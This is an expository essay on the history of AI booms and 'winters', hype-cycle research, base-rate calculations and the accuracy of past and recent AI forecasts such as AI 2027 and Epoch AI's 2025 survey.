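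Roger Schank, also of Yale, was much more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the field. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior defence officials. He also worried that researchers were leaving science to build products. He admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within ten years and hadn't delivered them.

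Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a "shakeout" among makers of AI computers and expert system companies, but he thought enough projects would succeed to keep government money coming. When someone in the audience asked whether DARPA might cut AI as it had cut speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a similar cut at "nil".

John McDermott doubted the whole mechanism. He thought customers with exaggerated hopes would learn what the technology could do and carry on, provided some of their systems were useful. When a questioner asked him for successful systems other than R1, he named three from other companies, but he didn't know how much their owners used them or how much they saved. He was surer about DEC, which had four or five more in use, including one that its sales staff were starting to work with. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", gentler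 than a winter, in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about his own agency. John McDermott's description fits the firms that quietly kept their rule-based programs, but not the investors, who left. Apart from Schank, the panelists mostly expected the field to avoid a disaster, even though they had met to discuss one. The panel is easy to misremember as a successful prediction because its name for the disaster lasted.

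### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were brittle, in that they became unreliable when their rules barely covered a case or didn't cover it at all. If DEC released a new disk drive, for example, R1 could not handle it until someone added its description and any new rules it required. A technician could compare the drive with similar ones and make a sensible guess. An expert system lacked the common sense to do this and could not learn from its mistakes.

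Engineers could deal with each failure by writing another rule, but this became expensive. The rules depended on one another, so changing a condition in one could stop others from applying when they should. Products and procedures also kept changing, so the rules had to be updated. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure for its expert systems. Companies that had bought the software to save on experts found that they needed to hire specialists to maintain it. Few could afford a team like DEC's, particularly since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

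Douglas Lenat tried to overcome brittleness with Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years of work before Cyc had enough rules to learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has some 30 million rules but never reached that point, partly because people could not make them all consistent with one another.

The companies that sold shells had a related problem. Most of the cost of an expert system lay in finding and writing the rules, and an empty shell left that work to the buyer. Senator writes that customers wanted complete products that already contained the knowledge of their own industry. Relational databases also moved from university and company laboratories into start-ups in these years, but ordinary companies could learn to fill and run them themselves. Oracle and its competitors built a thriving business selling them.

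Even a good expert system might have little effect on its user's work. Diagnosis is a small part of what a doctor does, so a program for diagnosis saved doctors little time. In airline reservations, several agents might handle the same booking over several days, and they needed a shared database more than advice from an expert system. An AI program was useful there only if engineers connected it closely to the database.

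General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo became fast enough to run Lisp well. Both companies had far more customers than the Lisp machine makers, so they could spread their development costs more widely. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, and most of the specialist Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s.

DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, though research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon helped later projects. Speech recognition had gone well, but other parts of the Strategic Computing Initiative had disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts put more pressure on the program. The agency turned to high-performance numerical computing. As in the 1970s, disappointing results coincided with a change in government priorities, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the shift away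 from AI.

The hardware collapse should be considered separately from the others, because cheaper computers ruined the companies that made Lisp machines but also let people run expert systems on ordinary office equipment. Suppliers can therefore fail while the technology becomes easier to adopt. The obstacle to adoption was the high cost of maintaining the rules, which cheaper hardware did little to reduce.

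### How long the winter lasted

The end of this second winter is harder to date than its beginning. Some accounts put it in 1993, Senator puts it in the mid-1990s, and Haigh describes a two-decade slump. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to its lowest point around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books were less than a third as common in 2010 as at their peak.

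Haigh used the same sorts of measures to argue that there was no winter in the 1970s, and they still show interest better than budgets. He says that grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and young researchers, but he found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established staff left in large numbers. South Korea's AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the winter was not worldwide.

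The choice of dates matters for a forecast about 2036. If a slump began in late 2028, it would end in late 2034 if it lasted six years, but in 2048 if it lasted twenty. This calculation would be of little use if research and adoption continued under other names, as they partly did in the 1990s.

The methods behind today's AI advanced during the winter. A 1986 paper popularised backpropagation, the method for training neural networks with several layers. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using them to read cheques. IBM's researchers improved speech recognition by training statistical models on large amounts of text, though they did not call this work AI. Neural networks still remained marginal until the 2010s. More money might have sped up their development, but they also needed computing power and data that did not yet exist.

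Expert systems survived as parts of ordinary software. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. During the 1990s the industry renamed the basic idea "business logic", and engineers used similar rules in network security. A man from a very large company had already said at the 1984 panel that his group was trying to drop the term "AI". DARPA officials later claimed that a planning program had saved enough during the Gulf War of 1990–91 to repay the agency's whole investment in AI, though the agency had an interest in justifying its spending.

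Papers from a conference that accepted only AI applications already in use also provide some evidence. The conference published 30 papers in 1989, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996, according to Senator. Five of the 1993 papers still had "expert" in their titles. Such a selective conference can't show how many companies were adopting AI, but it shows that some kept putting new systems to work through the worst years. This weakens the premise that a funding collapse stops institutional change. However, the change that continued was the spread of small components, none of which ran a company.

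### What the boom had promised

Muehlhauser examined this history for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to judge how much to discount current forecasts of human-level AI. He concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow programs with commercial uses. A collection of published forecasts he consulted had only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something similar, between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computer power towards estimates of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

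He admits that the evidence is mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc also had broad goals. Still, someone who bought an expert system in 1985 usually wanted a better way to configure computers or find faults in machinery.

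If Muehlhauser is right that few people were forecasting human-level AI at the time, the collapse is poor evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. It is better evidence that companies can overestimate the value of AI products even when the promises are modest. This is a reason to doubt that institutions will quickly adopt much more ambitious systems.

### Senator's comparison with language models

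Senator uses the expert systems boom to consider how the present AI boom may end. To measure researchers' interest, he counted papers at the main AAAI conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles. He found one in 2022 and two in 2023, then a sharp rise to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The 1980 conference had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles, and the 1982 conference had nine. Conferences have grown enormously since then, so it would be fairer to compare shares of all papers than totals.

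He compares the roughly $1 billion spent in 1985 with the more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment that Stanford University's AI Index reports for 2024. After adjusting for inflation, the later figure is still more than 80 times the earlier one. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the Stanford total includes company acquisitions and covers all of AI, while much of the 1985 spending went to companies' internal AI departments.

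Senator sees several similarities between the two booms. Language models are central to AI research and applications today, as expert systems were in the 1980s, and both booms depended on specialised hardware. He expects language models, like expert systems, to become components of larger systems. But manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories. Nvidia and other very rich corporations make today's hardware, which works with the rest of the computing industry's equipment.

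Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In *disillusionment*, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding disappears and researchers avoid its name, as happened with expert systems. In *realism*, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn where the technology works, skipping the "trough" in the consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as he thinks the internet did. He considers realism the most likely ending and hopes for it, but he gives no probabilities and doesn't rule out explosion.

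A technology can disappoint its investors and still prove useful. Investors in internet companies suffered a severe crash in 2000, yet the internet went on to transform commerce. Expert systems disillusioned the people who funded them, but the engineers who kept using rules became somewhat more realistic about what they could do. The engineers' experience is at least as relevant as the investors' to a forecast about who runs institutions.

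### How far the likeness holds

The most important technical difference is that a language model acquires its knowledge in training, and the same model can then help with contracts, software or medical questions. McDermott had to find and correct R1's errors rule by rule, and his work was useful only for configuring computers. Training one model for many tasks removes most of the cost that made expert systems uneconomic.

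Some of that cost remains, because companies still have to supply a model with their own procedures and current data, connect it to their databases and check the results. Language models can also be harder to repair. When R1 made a mistake, an expert could read the faulty rule and say what was wrong with it, but nobody can yet do that reliably with the billions of values in a language model.

AI may still be brittle, though in a different way from expert systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh changed a word or two in a famous probability puzzle about a car behind one of three doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching doors when switching no longer helped, even after the host had revealed the car. This shows clearly how a system can rely on familiar patterns, but the models he tested are now old, and the results are weak evidence about the error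 rates of current ones.

Commercial differences also make a simple repeat of the collapse less likely. Expert systems were mainly for employees of companies that could afford to build them, whereas hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. According to the Stanford figures that Senator cites, 78% of organisations use AI of some kind for at least one function. The largest AI developers each earn far more revenue in a year than companies spent on the whole field in 1985. Revenue on that scale makes customers unlikely to abandon the technology altogether, but investors could still lose heavily if developers' costs exceed it.

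The most uncomfortable parallel to today's forecasts is the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose planners also believed that existing methods would succeed once they had enough computing power. They were largely wrong about hand-written rules, because a faster computer could apply the rules more quickly but could not supply the missing ones. The same belief has a better basis today, because language models have improved as developers trained them with more computing power and data. The experience of the 1980s cannot show how much further they will improve.

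## Studies of hype cycles: does disappointment reliably follow excitement?

The slumps in AI can look like instances of the hype cycle, a pattern that people claim to see in many kinds of technology. If most technologies went through it, forecasters could draw on hundreds of other cases as well as AI's one or two winters. The best-known version comes from the consulting firm Gartner, where the analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first "hype cycle" chart in 1995. Gartner now tells clients that the method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time".

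### How Gartner's curve works

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages:

1. *Technology trigger.* A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, usually before anyone can buy a usable product.
2. *Peak of inflated expectations.* Start-ups crowd in with expensive early products, and the press begins to notice the faults.
3. *Trough of disillusionment.* Some early projects fail publicly and suppliers merge or close, while the remaining ones improve their products.
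4. *Slope of enlightenment.* Companies learn where the technology helps. Often far fewer than 5% of its potential users have adopted it when this stage begins.
5. *Plateau of productivity.* About 30% have adopted it, and mainstream use takes off.

The hype cycle chart plots a technology's visibility over time by combining two curves. A bell-shaped curve shows excitement, which rises as people repeat one another's hopes and then falls. An S-shaped curve shows the technology's performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

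Whether there is a trough depends on how the curves for excitement and real usefulness overlap. Suppose excitement contributes 100 points of visibility in year 2, 30 in year 4 and none in year 6. If usefulness contributes 0, 10 and 20 points in those years, total visibility falls into a deep trough, from 100 to 40 to 20. If the technology improves faster and usefulness contributes 10, 70 and 100 points, the totals are 110, 100 and 100, and hardly anyone notices a dip. So the model can predict a trough only if we already know how quickly the technology will improve, which is much of what people disagree about in the case of AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, complain that researchers have barely worked out how the two curves interact.

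Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle curve by "consensus assessment". They judge new technologies mainly by the amount of hype, and give more weight to performance and adoption for older ones. The curve always has the same shape, so a chart with twenty technologies in the trough is not evidence that disappointment follows excitement.

Linden and Fenn claim that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they allow many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Ghosts" work but attract too few users. Their 2003 list of ghosts included video on demand, which is now an ordinary way to watch television. Other technologies become extinct or disappear into larger products. A "phoenix" goes through the cycle repeatedly, and they give artificial intelligence as an example. With this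 many exceptions, it is hard to think of a technology whose history would count against the model.

A sceptic could still quote the phoenix label, but Linden and Fenn also say that one technology can be at different stages in different uses. Their signs of a fast-track technology include simplicity, several strong suppliers, use of existing infrastructure and a rapid move from consumers to companies, all of which fit chatbots. Their signs of a slow, "long-fuse" technology include regulatory problems, scarce skills and major changes to business processes, which fit an AI system that sets a ministry's budget. The same language model could therefore spread quickly as a tool for drafting letters and very slowly as a manager.

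### Tests of the curve

Testing the curve requires a measure of attention that doesn't depend on Gartner's analysts. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and generating electricity from gasified coal), it compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and internet searches. Steinert and Leifer concluded that they had to "strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and proposed that the firm calculate each technology's position on the curve from an explicit mathematical model.

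Three energy technologies are too few to give a rate of disappointment, so the study is stronger evidence against Gartner's method than against the pattern itself. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the evidence for the pattern nearly two decades after Gartner introduced it. They note that practitioners took an interest before scholars did, so companies were planning around the curve before many people had tested it. That could distort later tests, because if enough buyers wait for the trough, sales fall and the waiting helps cause it.

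The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that slump never recover. These figures are rough because they depend on judgments about what counts as a breakthrough or a slump. But if they are anywhere near right, the full cycle is unusual. The hype-cycle curve is also misleading because it always ends in recovery, while most of the technologies that slumped did not recover.

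In 1999 a colleague of Fenn's used the curve to correctly predict the dot-com bust, and Fenn has cited this as validation of the curve. But judging the method would require a list of all the other predictions that Gartner's analysts made, including the slumps they expected that never happened.

### Mitchell's explanation of overconfidence

Technologies in general may not follow the curve, but AI might if something about the subject makes people expect too much. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that it does, because researchers understand intelligence so poorly that they misjudge how far each success has brought them. She describes four fallacies behind their forecasts, and events in the five years since have supported her on some of them more than on others.

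One mistake Mitchell describes is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. People said this about the chess computer Deep Blue, and about GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Mitchell repeats an analogy by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. GPT-3 has turned out to be a poor example of this mistake, because developers built on the same basic method to make later models that write software, translate and answer medical questions. This doesn't prove that the method leads to human-level AI, but GPT-3 was evidently a step towards more general models.

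People also assume that whatever they find easy is easy for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell's examples of hard tasks include holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement. Computers have become good at conversation since 2021, but robots that can do general housework, which she lists among the field's long-promised products, are still rare.

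Mitchell's warning about names has aged best. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later chaired the panel on AI winters, complained about programmers who label code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Mitchell applies this to tests. A program could beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset by picking up statistical shortcuts and still comprehend other texts poorly. Developers still name tests after abilities, and buyers still have to check for themselves whether a high score carries over to their work.

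Lastly, Mitchell objects to the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Language models have no bodies, yet they have done far more intellectual work than this objection would lead one to expect. The objection may be stronger for physical work.

Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue. No winter has come since, but she didn't say when one would. Her argument also applies to pessimists, because if people understand intelligence too poorly to know that human-level AI is close, they can't be confident that it is far away either. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. If human level means doing nearly all intellectual work as well as people, his prediction was too early, but it seems much more plausible now than it did then.

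### Self-driving cars

Mitchell opens with predictions about self-driving cars that did not come true on time. In a 2015 headline, The Guardian predicted that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. A year later Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

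Several companies gave up in the following years. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and then expanded to other American cities. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week with about 1,500 cars, less than 0.2% of the number Musk had promised for 2020.

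This looks much like Gartner's curve, with a peak, a shakeout among suppliers and then real growth. It also tests whether disappointment leads to an AI winter. Mitchell quotes McDermott's 1984 scenario, in which autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" and funding for AI collapses. In 2020 there were fewer autonomous vehicles on the road than promised, but there was no AI winter, evidently because investors saw the failure as a problem with cars rather than with AI.

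But the case gives little support to the strong forecast. Ten years after The Guardian's headline, driverless taxis were a real business in a handful of cities but made up a tiny share of traffic.

### The Semantic Web

Histories of AI usually leave out a boom that began in the 1990s, when researchers hoped to build "software agents", programs that would act for people online. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and two colleagues proposed a way to make these agents work. They called it the Semantic Web, and under it sites would label their contents in a standard format. A clinic's page might state that Dr Rao is a dentist, works in Leeds and is free on Tuesday at three. A patient's agent could combine such facts from many sites and book the appointment.

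Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article warning that information-based companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, its author and a colleague wrote that the assumptions had been too high. Work on the Semantic Web continued through the 2000s, but the agents never arrived in the promised form. The labelling languages were complicated, and the software of the time couldn't make sense of ordinary text where labels were missing. Some parts did spread. Google and other companies use knowledge graphs, which are large databases of facts about people, places and things, and many websites use a simple shared vocabulary called schema.org.

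The evidence is mixed on whether this boom ended in a collapse. A Google Scholar search for "software agents" finds 463 items from 1990–94, 6,320 from 1995–99 and 16,700 from 2005–09. For 2020–24 it finds 13,700, only 18% below the peak. But in English-language books, the phrase became less than half as common between the early 2000s and the late 2010s. The Scholar figures are rough, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen warn, because a search also finds papers that mention the phrase only in passing. Together, the two sources suggest that academic interest held up fairly well while wider interest fell.

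Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also examined 16 published charts of AI's summers and winters. None of the charts mentions the Semantic Web or software agents, and together they show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, so the record people use to predict the next boom omits a sizable one. Part of the reason may have been that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation.

### Calculating a base rate

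*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual count of two booms and two collapses. It says AI has "essentially fallen apart twice", both times after a period of popular success.

Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, turns such a count into a forecast. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a boom ends in collapse. The rule starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that fit the record better. The chance of two collapses in two booms is *p*², so that is the weight. Under the rule, the chance of a third collapse is the weighted average of *p*, which is the area under *p*³ divided by the area under *p*² from 0 to 1, or (1/4)/(1/3) = 75%. For *s* collapses in *n* booms, the general formula is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

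The formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary collapse and one imaginary escape to the record and taking the proportion of collapses. With only two real booms, half of the data is imaginary, so the result is very uncertain. The same calculation gives a 90% chance that *p* is between 37% and 98%. The starting assumption also matters a lot. Someone who began by thinking that one boom in five collapses, and gave that belief as much weight as five observed cases, would end up at 43% after the same two collapses.

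The answer changes again with the list of booms.

| Booms counted | Collapses | Chance for the next boom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two in the usual histories | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Those two, plus the Semantic Web as a collapse | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Those two, plus the Semantic Web as a boom that merely faded | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| The usual two, but with no winter in the 1970s, as Haigh argues | 1 of 2 | 50% |
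| No winter in the 1970s, and the Semantic Web merely faded | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| The same three, plus self-driving cars as a boom that survived | 1 of 4 | 33% |

Every row is defensible, though the last one mixes booms in the whole field with a boom in a single application. The base rate from AI's own history is therefore somewhere between a third and four fifths, a range too wide to constrain forecasts much.

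The way the list was compiled is a worse problem than its length, because historians tend to identify booms by the winters that followed them. When interest in a technique grows and people keep using it, historians call it progress and don't count it as a boom. If a surge has to collapse to be counted, every boom on record will have collapsed, whatever the true rate. For example, if there had been ten surges of excitement about AI and two had collapsed, someone who counted only those two would use Laplace's rule to put the chance of the next surge collapsing at 75%. The full record would give 3/12, or 25%.

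The remedy is to define a boom before looking at how it ended. For example, one could define a boom as any five-year period in which the number of papers on a branch of AI at least tripled, and a collapse as a later fall of at least half. By that test, the growth in work on software agents in the late 1990s was a boom without a collapse. Spending would be a better measure than papers, but the figures for earlier decades are incomplete. None of the histories described here includes such a count, so there is no sound basis for applying the 75% to AI booms in general.

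### What a winter would do to a ten-year forecast

The base rate also gives the chance that a boom ends in collapse at some point, not the chance that it does so within a decade. By the conventional dates, the first AI boom lasted 18 years, from 1956 to 1974, and the expert systems boom lasted about seven, from 1980 to 1987. If the present boom began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same spans would put its end anywhere from 2029 to 2040. Some of the 75% chance of collapse therefore falls after 2036.

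If a collapse comes before then, even a six-year winter would leave at least four of the ten years outside it. If it began in 2033, institutions would already have had more than six further years to adopt AI, and a hospital or tax office wouldn't necessarily remove a system it relied on because investors had stopped funding new ones. Gartner's model doesn't imply a longer delay. Linden and Fenn expect a "normal" technology to go through the whole cycle, including the trough, in five to eight years, and a long-fuse one to take one or two decades. But by the end of the cycle only about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology, and adopting it is far short of letting it run their institutions.

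The effect on the strong forecast depends mostly on how much damage a winter would do. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 20% chance without a winter, and puts the chance of a winter before 2036 at 75%. If a winter would reduce the 20% to 5%, the overall chance is about 9%. If a winter would reduce it only to 15%, the overall chance is about 16%, and most of the doubt about the forecast comes from reasons other than winters.

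## Forecasts and surveys: how earlier ones turned out and what current ones say

People who distrust today's AI timelines often quote badly failed predictions from the 1950s and 1960s. They argue that experts have always thought human-level AI was about twenty years away, so we should be much less confident in forecasts that it will arrive soon. How much less confident depends on what the early researchers actually predicted and how accurate forecasts have been since.

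### The early predictions in context

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His better-known prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser, who read many early forecasts in their original context, dates it to 1960.

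In the same passage Simon wrote that comparative advantage would determine which jobs went to people and which to machines. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at nursing. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for bookkeeping and leave nursing to people. Simon expected people to keep some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that depend on face-to-face contact. He also expected them to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

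Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. That reading seems generous, because Simon wrote that machines would be able to do everything, and comparative advantage applies even then. In context, his forecast about jobs is much more moderate, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, for about 1994, give or take ten years. The 1970 forecast was for a stronger machine than the 1959 one, but it was also further off, at 24 years instead of 20.

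The most extreme prediction of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Another researcher, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation still circulates, and *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), an otherwise careful essay, repeats it as fact.

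Minsky was too optimistic in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Others were more cautious at the time. When Minsky offered bets about computers at a 1961 panel, John Pierce, who later led the ALPAC committee, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see the results. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after studying the question for under 15 hours, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits hindsight makes this hard to judge.

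The forecasts in the earliest known survey were also more cautious than the famous quotations. In 1972 Donald Michie of Edinburgh asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the same poll differently, saying that a majority expected to wait 50 years or more. The two accounts would agree if people chose from a list of fixed dates and the middle group picked "50 years". Either way, the typical answer fell at or before 2022. The quarter who expected success by 1992 were wrong. The largest group, the 42% who expected it after 2022, may yet prove right.

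### How much discount the old forecasts justify

Good's 1959 guess gives a rough idea of how much to discount current forecasts. He expected a machine brain within 20 years and thought it would soon make human work unnecessary. After 67 years, nobody has built a machine that does this, so the true wait is at least 3.3 times his estimate. If today's ten-year forecasts are too short by the same factor, they would come true around 2059.

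But this calculation uses one man's guess, which people remember partly because it was bold. A larger set of predictions might be fairer. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If forecasters in 1965 and 2005 both said "twenty years", their answers probably had little to do with the state of the technology.

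Their data came from a collection assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that they came from a narrow circle. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", but that would make 75 in total. The figure should probably be 19, because he also says that the first three groups account for about 70% of the forecasts, and 46 out of 65 is 71%.

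Whichever figure is right, the compilers could easily find forecasts by people they knew. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI and started the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser concludes that people should infer little from the pattern of dates. The collection is also a weak test of accuracy because a twenty-year forecast from 2011 doesn't come due until 2031. Only a handful of the forecasts are old enough to have failed by a wide margin, and those are mostly the famous ones.

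The record is also thin after about 1973, when few experts were forecasting human-level AI. Muehlhauser thinks this was partly because they had learned from the earlier failures, and he knows of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005. So a few prominent people were clearly overconfident early on, and then most experts made no forecasts for decades.

### Grading AI 2027

More recent forecasters have made their forecasts easier to check. Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, filled its scenario *AI 2027* with numbers that he and his co-authors could later compare with events. The scenario's dates were close to his median forecast when he began writing, as his co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

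In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 100% meant on schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the overall pace at about 65%.

That number depends on how they combined the results. The mean of the 15 separate predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors considered less informative about timelines than measures of what AI could do. They therefore grouped the predictions by subject before combining them, which lowered their score to between 58% and 66%.

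The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In the scenario, AI solved 85% of them by mid-2025, but the best real system still solved only about 81% at the end of the year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also goes through the story sentence by sentence. It says the forecasters were right that personal-assistant agents would struggle to gain wide use while coding agents began to change programmers' work. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap was two months at most. These judgments are looser than the numerical ones, and the forecasters were grading their own work.

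The AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in mid-2026 and raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the authors dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They call the changes minor.

The authors use the pace to revise their dates. If the scenario put a milestone 20 months after its publication in April 2025, it would take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace, arriving in mid-2027, and 33 months at 60%, arriving in early 2028. Kokotajlo gets roughly these dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work.

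The scenario was less accurate about how people and governments would react. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese state would be merging the country's AI projects and giving high priority to acquiring chips, and the authors think they would have heard if that had happened. They call their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they wonder whether the survey question they chose was a poor measure of public concern.

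Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, a 2021 story that described AI year by year up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the publication date might take it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history. That is a friendly review, since the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*. There is also a selection effect, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and with that many forecasters, some will do well partly by luck. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, after his story had started to look good.

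Other optimistic forecasts have a more mixed record. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. A forum post of the same name graded its predictions about two years later. According to the post, the essay was wrong that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. AI revenue was well below what the essay had projected, and the prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was still unresolved.

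### Forecasters who expected too little

Aschenbrenner overestimated revenue, but most people who made numerical forecasts for 2025 underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's answers to a survey about that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress.

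| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
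| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the tests were mostly good. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. By the end of 2024 the companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, to at most $19 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. Like *AI 2027*, the forecasters expected the public to worry much more than it did. The two results are not fully independent, because the AI Futures Project helped with Epoch AI's analysis.

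The survey's one-year forecasts also do little to settle the argument about timelines. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. People who expect a long wait may predict the same test scores as everyone else, because they mainly disagree about whether high scores lead to AI that can do whole jobs.

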